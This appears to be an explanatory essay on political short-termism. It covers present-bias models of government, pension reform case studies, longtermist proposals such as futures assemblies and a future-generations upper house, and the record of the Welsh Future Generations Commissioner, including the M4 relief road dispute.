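# Political short-termism as present bias, and longtermist proposals to reform government

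## Do elected governments have a present bias?

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to favour policies with early benefits over policies with larger but later ones, whatever the cause. They leave flood defences unrepaired, let public debt grow, and allow foreseeable shortages to develop in pension schemes. Many writers compare this to what economists call present bias in individuals. For example, a smoker sincerely plans to quit next month and, when next month arrives, plans to quit the month after.

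A person who expects their resolve to weaken can make it hard in advance to back out, and a government with a present bias might do the same. In 2021 the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, who trace short-termism to several causes, proposed a set of new institutions to counter it. They wrote as longtermists, people who hold that positively shaping the far future is of great moral importance because so many people may live in it. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations. But committing in advance only helps a government that starts out wanting to act for the long term, since one that never cared about the later benefit has no reason to commit itself.

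### Two ways of discounting

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, δ, a number below 1. Under constant discounting, a person multiplies the value of a benefit by δ for each period of delay, so benefits now, one period away and two periods away have weights of 1, δ and δ². A constant discounter can be very impatient, but never changes plans merely because a date has come closer. In an example from Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), a constant discounter who prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow must also prefer $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days.

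Present bias adds a second number, β, also below 1, which shrinks the weight on everything later than now. The weights become 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. Suppose β is 0.5, and ignore δ, which hardly matters over a day or two. A chore takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 the day after. Doing it today is worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the person declines. Doing it tomorrow is worth −3 + 5 = +2, so the person plans to do it then. When tomorrow comes, doing it that day is again worth −1, so the person declines again. Economists call this a preference reversal, a change of choice between an earlier and a later reward caused only by the passage of time.

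### How an election can turn a patient party into a procrastinator

This pattern can arise in government even if politicians don't have weak wills. Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, derived it from a model of two parties whose members discount at the same constant rate as the citizens. Their key assumption is that a party values public benefits fully only while it holds office, when it gets the political credit and can use a good bridge or a healthy budget to advance its other policies. In opposition, it values the same benefits at a fraction α of their worth.

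A party in office therefore gives a benefit k terms away a weight of δᵏ[p + (1 − p)α], where p is its chance of governing in that term. Since the party already governs, p is 1 for the current term, but it is less than 1 for every later term. This drop in p has the same effect as β.

If δ = 0.95 per term, and the party in office has a 50% chance of holding office in any later term and places no value on benefits enjoyed in opposition (α = 0), then its weights on successive terms are 1, 0.475, 0.451, 0.429 and so on. This is exactly the present-biased series with β = 0.5. A project that costs 12 once and yields 1 every term from then on has benefits worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 to citizens, so they should want it. The table compares citizens with the party in office and with a government that is impatient but not present-biased, discounting at a constant 0.9 per term.

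| Who is judging | Build this term | Build next term |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 20 − 12 = +8 | 19 − 11.4 = +7.6 |
| Party in office | 10.5 − 12 = −1.5 | 9.5 − 5.7 = +3.8 |
| Merely impatient government | 10 − 12 = −2 | 9 − 10.8 = −1.8 |

The party in office opposes building now but favours building next term, whichever party then governs. Waiting forgoes one term's benefit, worth 1, but reduces the party's expected cost by 6.3, because there is an even chance that its rival will bear the cost instead. After the election, the winner makes the same calculation, values building immediately at −1.5, and also waits. The impatient government never reverses its preference in this way, because it opposes the project at any date.

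The length of the delay depends on the project's cost. With these numbers, Furusawa and Lai's formulas imply that either party builds immediately if the project costs less than about 1.9, and that neither ever builds if it costs more than 10.5. At costs in between, each party would pay if it had to, but would rather the other did. One possible outcome is that both parties leave the decision partly to chance. A project costing 6 then has about a 9.5% chance of going ahead in any term, so citizens wait around ten terms for something worth more than three times its cost.

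Even the project costing 12 may proceed if the parties can build it in stages. Each government could complete, say, half of what remains, on the understanding that one defection ends the arrangement for good. A party with a steady 60% chance of holding office would value the benefits at 12.4, so it would build too. Furusawa and Lai also find that projects generally go ahead sooner when voters reward the builder at later elections.

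This result depends heavily on α, however, which nobody has measured in this setting. If parties in opposition still gave public benefits half their value, building now would be worth +3.25 to the governing party. It would then no longer refuse outright to build, but it would still prefer to leave the job to the next government (+5.7), creating a standoff. Furusawa and Lai support the model with anecdotes, such as the speed of railway building in one-party China, and do not test it statistically. The model shows that elections can create a present bias, but the size of that bias in any actual country remains an open question.

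### Patient people, inconsistent committees

Jackson and Yariv found another source of present bias, which doesn't require elections. Suppose two people, each consistent over time, have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose whatever gives them the larger total satisfaction. If they are offered 10 units each now or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. Delay reduces the value of the rewards faster for the impatient person, so the patient person's preference has more influence over more distant choices.

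Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people differ in patience, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and does not simply follow one person must be inconsistent over time. Majority voting, however, does not produce a simple present bias. It can produce cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

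Millner and Heal (2015) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that, for groups, sticking to a plan and judging every day by the same rule are separate properties. The pair above reverse their decision only if they restart the calculation each day. If they kept the first day's weights, they would wait for the 15 as planned. A newly elected government presumably does start afresh, but that is a claim about politics that the arithmetic cannot establish.

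In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked 60 participants to act as "social planners", choosing payments for others who differed in patience. Token colours represented dates, and each recipient's assigned discount factor determined the cash value of each colour. Three quarters of the planners chose in a present-biased way, and only one was consistent throughout. Nobody had to wait for a payment, so the planners' own impatience cannot explain the result. It came from how they balanced one person's gain against another's, which is also a large part of a finance minister's job.

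### What else could look like present bias

Much short-sighted policy has causes other than present bias (β). A minister with a short horizon, who counts only what happens before the next election, sees no value in later benefits and so does not want a successor to provide them. A constant risk that a project will fail, say 2% a year, works like a lower δ, making distant benefits less attractive without causing a preference reversal. Another cause is distrust, or doubt that later politicians will honour a promise rather than spend the money on something else. A government can also be consistently indifferent, over decades, to people not yet born.

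The distinction is hard to draw from the outside, because in each case the flood wall is not built. The difference is that a present-biased government would gladly commit today to paying later, then try to back out when the payment came due.

### Why some democracies invest anyway

Models of this kind explain delay better than action, and some elected governments do act. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs examines when democracies make "policy investments", which impose costs on society now for larger benefits to society later. Boston summarises the answer as three conditions in *Governing for the Future* (2014).

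Politicians need some electoral safety to invest for the long term. That safety may come from a divided opposition, public inattention, or a crisis so visible that voters accept sacrifices as unavoidable. Politicians also need confidence in the long-term return, including confidence that their successors will not spend the money set aside. Long chains of cause and effect make the return hard to predict, and Jacobs treats prediction as a separate obstacle.

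His remaining condition concerns organised groups. Unlike most voters, an employers' federation or a trade union follows policy closely and cares about costs well beyond the next election. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, explains why such groups still usually don't press for investment. Employers who expect their pension contributions to rise steeply over 40 years could pay more now to build up a fund. Or they could persuade the government to cut the pensions of future retirees, which solves their problem and costs them nothing today. Jacobs calls this second option delayed redistribution, and a far-sighted group will nearly always prefer it. Investment becomes attractive only if the people who would lose from the shift can block it.

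Political scientists usually blame institutions that disperse power for preventing painful reform, but these institutions can also make long-term investment more likely. If neither side can shift the cost onto the other, and both fear the consequences of inaction, paying early may be the only option they can agree on.

Britain's 1986 pension reform shows what happens when one side can shift the cost of a policy onto others. Margaret Thatcher's government had first proposed a true investment, which would have abolished the state earnings-related pension for people retiring after 2010 and required everyone to save in an employer's scheme or a personal account. Firms with their own schemes would immediately have paid an extra 3 percentage points of payroll tax, and the Treasury would have lost £1 billion in the first year. In return, the state would have saved £26 billion a year by 2033, at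 1985 prices. Employers also stood to gain, because under existing plans the contribution rate, which they shared with workers, was projected to rise from 2% of earnings in 1991 to 10.6% in 2033.

Thatcher was very secure politically, with a huge majority, a split opposition and a healthy economy. But employers objected to the early costs, and they had a cheaper alternative because the unions and welfare groups that would have defended future pensioners had no influence over the government. The cabinet backed down. The final law kept the state scheme but cut it deeply, delayed most of the cuts for many years, and made personal accounts optional. The government expected the new plan to cost £750 million over five years, with no rise in contributions, and still to halve spending on these pensions by 2033, at future pensioners' expense.

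Canada's position in the 1990s was similar in several ways. The governing Liberals also faced a divided opposition under first-past-the-post voting, and the Canada Pension Plan was in no immediate danger of running out of money, though its actuaries projected that the contribution rate would have to rise from 5.6% to 14.2% by 2030. But Ontario and Quebec each held an effective veto over changes. Ontario's government, which was close to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% cap on contributions. Quebec's government, which had links to organised labour, rejected most cuts. Neither could get everything it wanted, and in 1998 they agreed with Ottawa to make modest benefit cuts and nearly double the contribution rate, to 9.9%, within six years. The plan would invest the early surplus in a fund to keep the rate at that level for decades.

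The United States fits the pattern too, under less favourable conditions. In 1977 and 1983, presidents with no assurance of re-election signed large early increases in the payroll tax for Social Security, the public pension programme. The 1977 increase was then the largest in the country's peacetime history, at more than 0.4% of national income a year over its first four years. Business wanted benefit cuts and the left wanted money from general taxation, and each blocked the other. Social Security was also close to insolvency both times, which gave politicians an excuse for unpopular measures. Jacobs replies that the crisis explains why they acted but not why they raised taxes, since it would have excused benefit cuts just as well. The Canadian case, which involved no such crisis, makes this reply fairly convincing.

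The size of the long-term gain is less certain. Officials expected the 1977 law to keep the programme sound for 50 years, but by 1982 it was nearly bankrupt again. They expected the 1983 law to keep it sound until 2060, but *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008) reports that by 2007 the trustees' projection had slipped to 2041. Jacobs classifies policies by the trade-off that politicians believed they were making. That is reasonable for explaining their choices, but a policy he counts as an investment may not bring the benefits they expected.

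These cases do not fit the two-party model well. In that model, a dominant party is the most willing to pay for an expensive project, yet Thatcher's government retreated while American governments with a much weaker hold on power went ahead. The model also has no third party that a government can make pay instead. The British episode resembles a preference reversal, since the government supported a costly plan and then dropped it, but it changed its decision because employers lobbied, not merely because the date approached. An abandoned plan is weak evidence of present bias unless one knows why the government abandoned it.

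Jacobs's theory rests on only a handful of cases in one field, pensions, where money moves easily from one group to another. He acknowledges that it applies only to problems that affect organised interests. Future pensioners had unions to speak for them in Ottawa and Washington, but people who will be born in the next century have no such representatives.

### Are voters impatient, or just doubtful?

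Electoral safety would matter less if voters were willing to make sacrifices now for later benefits, but the usual assumption is that they are not. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) tested that assumption with a survey experiment on Social Security, which a polling firm ran on American adults in two waves in 2008. Participants read that the programme would eventually run short, forcing tax rises and benefit cuts, and that smaller sacrifices now would prevent this. Some were randomly assigned to read that the shortage would come in five years, and others that it would come in 40.

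In their summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report that support was nearly 20 percent higher with the five-year date. Pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, explained little of this difference, and doubt that the benefit would arrive explained much more. The date had less effect on participants who were told that the reform was simple to carry out, and it made no detectable difference among people who trusted the government to spend money well. In the first wave, which covered 1,067 people, the date shifted willingness to pay by about 18 points on a 100-point scale among the least trusting participants who had not been told that the reform was simple.

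The evidence on trust is only suggestive, because the researchers could assign dates at random but not trust, and trusting people may differ in other ways that the statistical controls missed. Later survey work has not always found the same link. The random reassurance is better evidence in principle, but in the first wave it barely changed how likely people thought the reform was to succeed, which leaves some doubt about how it worked. The experiment also varied the timing of only the benefits. To detect present bias, researchers would have to postpone the costs as well and see whether people who refused to pay now would agree to pay in ten years. Jacobs and Matthews do show that a voter who rejects a long-term policy may care about the future but doubt that the promised benefits will arrive.

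The comparison with individuals therefore holds up better as theory than as a description of what governments have done. Parties of patient people can procrastinate exactly as a smoker does, and so can committees, but the outcomes in the pension cases depended mainly on who could make someone else pay, and the survey results mainly on who believed the government. Also, a smoker who puts off quitting is the one who has to quit later, while a governing party that puts off a burden has a fair chance of leaving it to its opponents and a better chance of leaving it to people who cannot object.

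## How could government be redesigned to weigh the long-term future?

If humanity survives only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and future people will probably outnumber those alive today by thousands or millions to one. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by John and MacAskill, builds on this estimate. As longtermists, they also hold that future people matter as much as present ones. They focus on government because states together spend more than $25 trillion a year and because laws shape what people regard as acceptable, but they note that elected officials usually plan only two to five years ahead.

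People can accept most of their proposals without this premise. A flood wall may repay its cost within a lifetime, and anyone who cares about their grandchildren has reason to want it. The premise matters more for details, such as whether governments should count effects 500 years away when they assess a new law.

John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism by what officials know, what they want and what their institutions let them do. Officials know little about the distant future, so they reasonably give uncertain benefits less weight, but they also make avoidable mistakes, such as assuming that a new threat will resemble the last one. Governments may have expected the coronavirus to behave like SARS and MERS, for example. Officials also care about themselves and people they know, all of whom are alive now, and they may have a pure time preference. Even well-informed and well-meaning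 officials face elections, budget forecasts that stop after a decade at most, and successors who can break the promises they inherit.

Present bias is only a small part of this list. It resembles the procrastination listed among officials' motives and the broken promises listed among institutional causes. Devices for binding later governments appear only in the closing ideas for further research, beside longer election cycles and extra votes for parents. That would be a serious gap if present bias were the main problem, but the pension cases suggest that it is not.

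### Research institutes inside government

The simplest of the four reforms is mainly meant to inform officials. Governments would set up research institutes to track long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators and estimate the effects of policies. To keep politicians from steering the work, the institutes would choose their own topics, and professional associations might appoint the researchers. The legislature might also have to read and respond to the reports.

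John and MacAskill cite the US Office of Technology Assessment as their main precedent. It advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies on subjects from health science to space technology. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful to very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped save about $60 billion.

This is good evidence that staff valued the reports, but weaker evidence that the reports led Congress to take a longer view, since even a short-sighted legislature would want to save money. Congress abolished the office in 1995 despite its popularity with staff. Better information also helps only where ignorance is the obstacle. Margaret Thatcher's cabinet already had cost projections to 2033 when it dropped its pension plan.

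### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly is a permanent body of randomly chosen citizens that advises government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill suggest 50 to 250 members, who would serve full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. Members would choose their own subjects and could summon experts. The proposal targets short-termism in both motives and institutions, because members would not need to win elections or please donors, and their only task would be to think about the future.

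No government had created a futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote, so they point to ordinary citizens' assemblies. Ireland set one up in 2016, and its deliberations led to the referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and shaped the country's climate plan. A futures assembly could not compel anyone. It would have influence because its members would resemble the whole population, and they argue that governments that ignored it would therefore put their reputations at serious risk.

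France offers a good test because President Emmanuel Macron had publicly promised to act. He asked 150 randomly selected citizens how to cut carbon emissions by 40% before 2030, and they met over seven sessions from October 2019 to June 2020. They approved 149 measures. Macron committed to 146 and promised to pass them on "unfiltered", though observers of the debates already doubted that promise in *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021).

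*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, June 2021) reported that the government had accepted 10% of the convention's proposals unchanged, modified or weakened 37% and rejected 53%. According to *Citizens panel slams French government response*, a news report republished by Modern Ghana, the citizens gave the government 3.7 out of 10 overall and only 2.5 for its chances of meeting the emissions target.

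The convention's longer-term record is better. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in modified form. Some of these had not been part of the established political debate before the convention met. But the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals than to vague ones. "Modified" can cover anything from redrafting a measure to removing its main effect.

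Macron adopted only some of the convention's proposals and still won re-election in 2022, so any damage to his reputation was not enough to remove him from office. Giraudet (2022), who observed the convention with colleagues, wants stronger commitments on how governments must follow up such proposals. Unlike the French convention, a permanent assembly could raise a neglected proposal again every year. But it would speak for people who cannot vote, so a government might lose even less by ignoring it.

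### Speaking for an imagined future

The case for futures assemblies also depends on people arguing differently when their job is to represent the future. Experiments in Japan support this. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo had proposed that some people in a negotiation should play an "imaginary future generation", and Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tried the idea with students at Kochi University of Technology in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

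Students played in groups of three, one group after another, with each group standing for a generation. The first group could share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. Five groups that always took the larger sum would receive 9,000 yen in all (3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing), while five that always took the smaller sum would receive 13,500.

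In some chains of groups, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This delegate had no financial reason to do so, since the money depended on the group's own choice. The researchers analysed 180 students in 12 chains and used a questionnaire to identify "prosocial" students, who tend to value other people's gains as well as their own. The table shows how many groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum.

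| Groups | Without a delegate | With a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| All three members prosocial | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| At least one member not prosocial | 0 of 9 (0%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |

Delegates also seem to have persuaded the other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups without a delegate. Discussions lasted nearly six minutes on average with a delegate and three and a half without.

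These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because the 60 decisions were not independent. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and one chain with delegates chose the sustainable option every time. Kamijo and colleagues also worry that the Japanese students may have been trying to please their professors, and that seeing the next "generation" in the waiting room affected their choices.

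Results elsewhere are mixed. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) found in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* that the method did not work on city dwellers in Bangladesh. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 950 responses to a 2021 online survey in Taiwan in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*. Asking people to imagine themselves as members of a future generation raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though nobody had to pay the tax. They also cite an experiment in which the method did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

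A futures assembly would have a harder job than the delegates in Kochi did, because those delegates knew exactly what the next group wanted, which was more yen, and took part in the decision itself.

### Posterity impact statements

Many countries require an assessment of environmental damage before certain projects go ahead. John and MacAskill would similarly require a posterity impact statement, a published assessment of a proposed law's long-run effects, for every bill with significant effects beyond the usual window of two to four years. A bill's sponsors would have to investigate those effects, and their opponents could use the findings against them, so the reform is meant to improve both what legislators know about the long term and their incentives to consider it.

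Legislators could make the statements universal, as Lord John Bird proposed for British public bodies in a 2020 bill that did not become law. Under his bill, assessments would have covered at least the next 25 years, and a body that skipped one would have had to publish its reasons. Alternatively, a minority of legislators or a court could have the power to demand a statement.

A politician who sponsors a harmful bill suffers only embarrassment under "soft" liability, but faces formal penalties under "hard" liability. For example, sponsors might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage that the bill's impact statement predicts. John and MacAskill would let expected benefits offset expected costs, so that sponsors have a reason to look for both.

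They also want a zero rate of pure time preference and no cut-off date. If officials discount at 3% a year, a harm worth £1 billion in 200 years counts as about £2.7 million today. With no pure time preference, it counts in full unless officials have another reason to discount it, such as doubt that it will happen. Officials would leave out an effect only if there were no reason to think the law made it more likely.

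A bill's sponsor has an incentive to be optimistic about its long-term effects, and nobody can check the estimate for decades. An insurer would have a reason to be sceptical, but only if it expected to still be in business when it had to pay. A larger problem is that much political short-termism consists of doing nothing. A government that leaves a sea wall unrepaired may propose no bill, and so would never have to publish a statement of long-term effects.

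### An upper house for people not yet born

The last reform is much more radical, and John and MacAskill call it speculative. The legislature would have a lower house to represent people alive today and an upper house to represent all future generations, and both would have to approve every law. Only this one of the four reforms could hold later governments to a plan, since they could not repeal a long-term law without the upper house's consent.

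A lottery among eligible voters would fill the upper house, perhaps with some places for experts, also drawn by lot. The house's only constitutional task would be to set measurable long-term targets, with help from an independent research body, and to pursue them. Members would have to justify each proposal by citing a target.

The pensions of upper house members would depend on what happened decades later. In one version, the size of the pension would depend on how far the country had met the targets. In another, the upper house sitting at that later date would decide what its predecessors deserved. This is meant to create a chain of incentives, since each house would be judged by a later one.

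Suppose the delay is 30 years. Members of the house in 2030 want good pensions, so they try to please the house of 2060, which will award them. But the house of 2090 will judge the members of 2060, partly on how they awarded those pensions. If it would penalise them for rewarding policies that used up the country's groundwater, they will not reward such policies, and members in 2030 will have less reason to adopt them. Members in 2030 would then care about groundwater in 2090, even though their own pensions would be settled in 2060.

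The chain breaks if members doubt that the house will last, because a house that expects to be the last can reward its predecessors however it likes. With a 2% risk of abolition each year, there is a 55% chance that the house of 2030 will be judged, and only a 30% chance that its judges will be judged in turn.

The house could also survive but judge its predecessors by the wrong standard. Each house rewards whatever it expects the next one to approve of, and nothing ties that approval to the welfare of future people. If every house grants its predecessors full pensions and expects the same from its successors, members lose the incentive to plan for the long term. The scheme also depends on members who care about money due in 30 years, who are not very short-sighted to begin with. John and MacAskill concede that it would need stronger research institutions and a more long-term culture than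 any modern country has.

### Why they put modest reforms first

Their other reason for caution is what happened in Israel and Hungary. In 2001 the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner for future generations and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes an office with at most four staff and a budget of about €400,000 a year. The commissioner saw nearly all draft laws and could decide how long to spend evaluating each one. This meant he could delay bills, which could be serious if a budget bill was urgent.

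Shoham rarely used it, for fear of antagonising the Knesset. The office still started 166 legislative initiatives, 93 of which succeeded. But when Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody filled the post, although the law required it, and the Knesset abolished it in 2010. Members objected to the cost and to the commissioner's authority to interfere, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). One complained of an outsider "depriving us of our role".

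Hungary created a strong ombudsman for future generations in 2008. In 2012 it moved the work into a general human rights office, under a deputy with fewer powers.

John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. "Partisan" does not quite fit the Israeli case, because the law had broad support when it passed and the resentment came from legislators defending their own role. Either way, modest bodies are easier to create and less likely to provoke repeal, and they might gradually make stronger ones acceptable.

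Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, examines eight independent bodies set up to represent future generations, four of which governments later dismantled. Rose finds that governments can and do create such bodies, even in unfavourable conditions, although some philosophers argue that a short-sighted government would never create a strong one. Bodies with real power, however, risk being dismantled. The safest are neither too strong nor too weak, and they and the politicians depend on each other. The Welsh commissioner, who can review and recommend but not delay a law, has already outlasted the original Israeli and Hungarian offices. Eight cases cannot establish much, and Rose compares formal powers, not effects on policy.

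### Can anyone speak for future people?

Unlike voters, people who do not exist yet can't dismiss a representative who misjudges what they want, so a commissioner or assembly member might present personal opinions as the wishes of future generations. *Rethinking Future Generations* makes the related criticism that several methods, including the Japanese one, assume future people will want what people want today.

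Shoham tried to leave future people the widest possible range of choices rather than define what they want. This meant, for example, protecting drinking water, food production and clean air. The approach works well for things that almost any population would need. It helps less in deciding whether to borrow for a railway, which leaves later generations with both a railway and a debt. Choosing members by lot limits the influence of any one person's politics, but it does not make the group answerable to the people it represents.

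Another weakness of these proposals is that they rely on prediction. John and MacAskill say it is a bias to respond more to vivid risks than to abstract social trends. An online critique, *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, cites the twentieth-century overpopulation scare as a counterexample. People who vaguely trusted that humanity would feed itself were right, while experts who forecast shortages were wrong and helped inspire mass sterilisation in India and China. The example is powerful, but it is a stronger objection to bodies that can act on forecasts than to those that only publish them. Ignoring the future also means relying on a forecast, that nothing important will change.

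Measurable targets would make an upper house easier to judge, but its members would be tempted to neglect whatever isn't measured. They would also be tempted to choose easy targets, since the house would help write them. John and MacAskill would involve an independent body and update the targets regularly to correct mistakes, but these updates could also let the house lower targets that become inconvenient.

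Unlike the advisory reforms, an upper house chosen by lot would take formal power from present voters, because it could block laws that most of them want. The best reply is that present voters already impose debts and pollution on people who have no vote, and that the lower house would keep its own veto. But the survey evidence on Social Security suggests that people accept long-term policies more readily when they trust the government, and an unelected chamber that overruled them might weaken that trust.

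### What governments have adopted since 2021

Governments have so far chosen the milder options. In September 2024 world leaders adopted a UN Declaration on Future Generations and agreed to review it in 2028 (Tilbury, 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). The UN secretary-general also proposed a special envoy, but in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which adds an existing check on how major proposals affect young people to the Commission's standard policymaking rules and promises an index of fairness between generations. Rose and Hoffmann report that Germany's parliament has widened the remit of its advisory council on sustainable development to include "future-related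 matters". Kenya's Senate has a Futures Caucus, according to SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, and the Dutch government applies a ["Generation Test"]() to its policies.

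## What has the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales achieved?

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to take the long term into account, and it created a commissioner to encourage them to do so. It is one of the milder reforms, and because it has been in force for over a decade, Wales is the best place to see what such reforms do.

### How the Act works

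*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, gives the fullest account of the Act. The Act now covers 56 public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government itself. Each body sets its own objectives and must contribute as much as it can to seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. These goals can conflict. For example, a new motorway might make Wales more prosperous but its wildlife less resilient, and the Act has no formula for weighing one against the other.

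The Act also prescribes five ways of working. Public bodies must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, consider how their objectives affect the goals and each other, collaborate, and involve the people concerned. These duties govern how a body reaches a decision more than what it decides. They resemble the soft-liability version of John and MacAskill's posterity impact statements, since a body that ignores them risks little more than criticism.

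The Auditor General for Wales and the commissioner both monitor how public bodies apply the Act. The Auditor General examines whether bodies follow the five ways of working when they set their objectives and act on them. The commissioner gives advice, does research and publishes a major report before each Senedd election. Both told the committee that their roles overlap under the Act, and they have divided the work between them by written agreement.

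Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the office with about £1.6 million a year. The public sector that the office is meant to guide spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £19,000 for every pound the office receives.

The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, a formal inquiry into how a public body takes account of the long term. The body must take part, supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out. The commissioner cannot veto a decision, fine anyone or take a public body to court. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the committee that his is "the weakest type of Commissioner role" in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner can set and enforce legal standards.

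### The M4 relief road

The decision most often credited to the Act concerns the M4, south Wales's main motorway, which narrows to two lanes each way in the Brynglas Tunnels at Newport. The Welsh Government planned a new stretch of motorway, known as the black route, across protected wetlands south of the city. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it in evidence to a public inquiry, but the inspector recommended building it.

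In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment. He gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had, and would have refused the scheme for that reason even if the money had been available. Howe praised the decision, according to Nation.Cymru, while critics said the road would have attracted investment to Wales.

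It is hard to say how much the Act influenced this decision. Any government might cancel an expensive road, and a first minister who cared about wetlands could have protected them without the Act. The Act and Howe's evidence did give Drakeford a respectable reason to overrule the inspector. But Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused a particular decision.

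The cancellation is also a poor test of whether the Act can overcome political short-termism. It saved the government a large sum straight away, so it was not a policy investment. Since the road's supporters also claimed long-term benefits, the dispute was partly about what kind of future Wales should pursue.

Seven years later, the question is open again. Plaid Cymru now governs Wales, where the congestion persists and the Act still applies. On 6 October 2026, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Later that day, the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026).

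The options could include a new motorway or bigger tunnels, according to a BBC report that Ames (2026) quotes in *In search of the least best solution*. The government also promised five years of smaller improvements. But an earlier review had left out tolls and road charging, one of the few ways to reduce traffic without building anything, because ministers were not pursuing them.

Ministers have ruled out the black route itself. Labour cancelled it in office, but *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) reports that the party's leader, Ken Skates, now backs an amended version. Black, a Liberal Democrat councillor, suspects opportunism. *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* (Groves, 2026) reports that Labour put down a motion on 21 October calling the government's plans "inadequate". Campaigners quoted in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*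 (Mansfield, 2026) replied that the financial and environmental objections of 2019 still stand.

Labour's change of mind resembles the two-party model of procrastination, in which a party prefers a project to be built while its rival is paying for it. But Labour may just have decided that its earlier position was wrong, or that the road would win votes in Newport. The Act was in force throughout, and it has not settled whether the road should be built.

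### What the auditors and legislators found

The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, assessed the whole system in *No Time to Lose* (April 2025). He found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing planning and everyday decisions, but was not producing the "system-wide change" its designers intended. Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and the health service had particularly far to go.

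Walker, the commissioner, similarly told the committee that public bodies were getting better at applying the Act, but that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. In the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, Walker admits to being "frustrated at progress".

The Senedd committee also called the results mixed. Supporters described new teams and a culture change inside government, while the campaign group Climate Cymru complained of "tick-box exercises". Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, cited an estimate that half of Welsh Government spending harms the climate and nature. The committee's staff consulted nearly 350 members of the public, few of whom knew much about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but many said public bodies ignored their views. One said the council listened only about minor things, "like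 picking benches for a park".

Most of this is testimony, often from organisations that the Act binds or that campaign to strengthen it. Harder evidence is scarce, partly because of how the Act works. Public bodies do not have to use the national indicators to track their own progress, and their objectives cover different periods, from five years or less to more than a decade. Walker said that the lack of a common framework makes it "impossible" to assess progress towards those objectives. Crompton has not tried to judge whether the Act gives value for money and doubts that anyone could.

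Vale of Glamorgan Council said that local partnerships of public bodies spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan required by the Act. Public Health Wales asked whether the Act had made anyone focus more on long-term outcomes, or had only added reports.

Walker's *Future Generations Report 2025* made 50 recommendations, and Crompton made four. The Labour government then in office replied to the most important ones as follows.

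| Recommendation | Made by | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time | Commissioner | Rejected |
| Encourage spending on prevention in other ways as well | Auditor General | Rejected |
| Set budgets earlier and for several years at a time | Commissioner | Accepted in principle, within limits set by UK budgets and elections |
| Look again at how public bodies measure the Act's effects | Auditor General | Accepted in principle |
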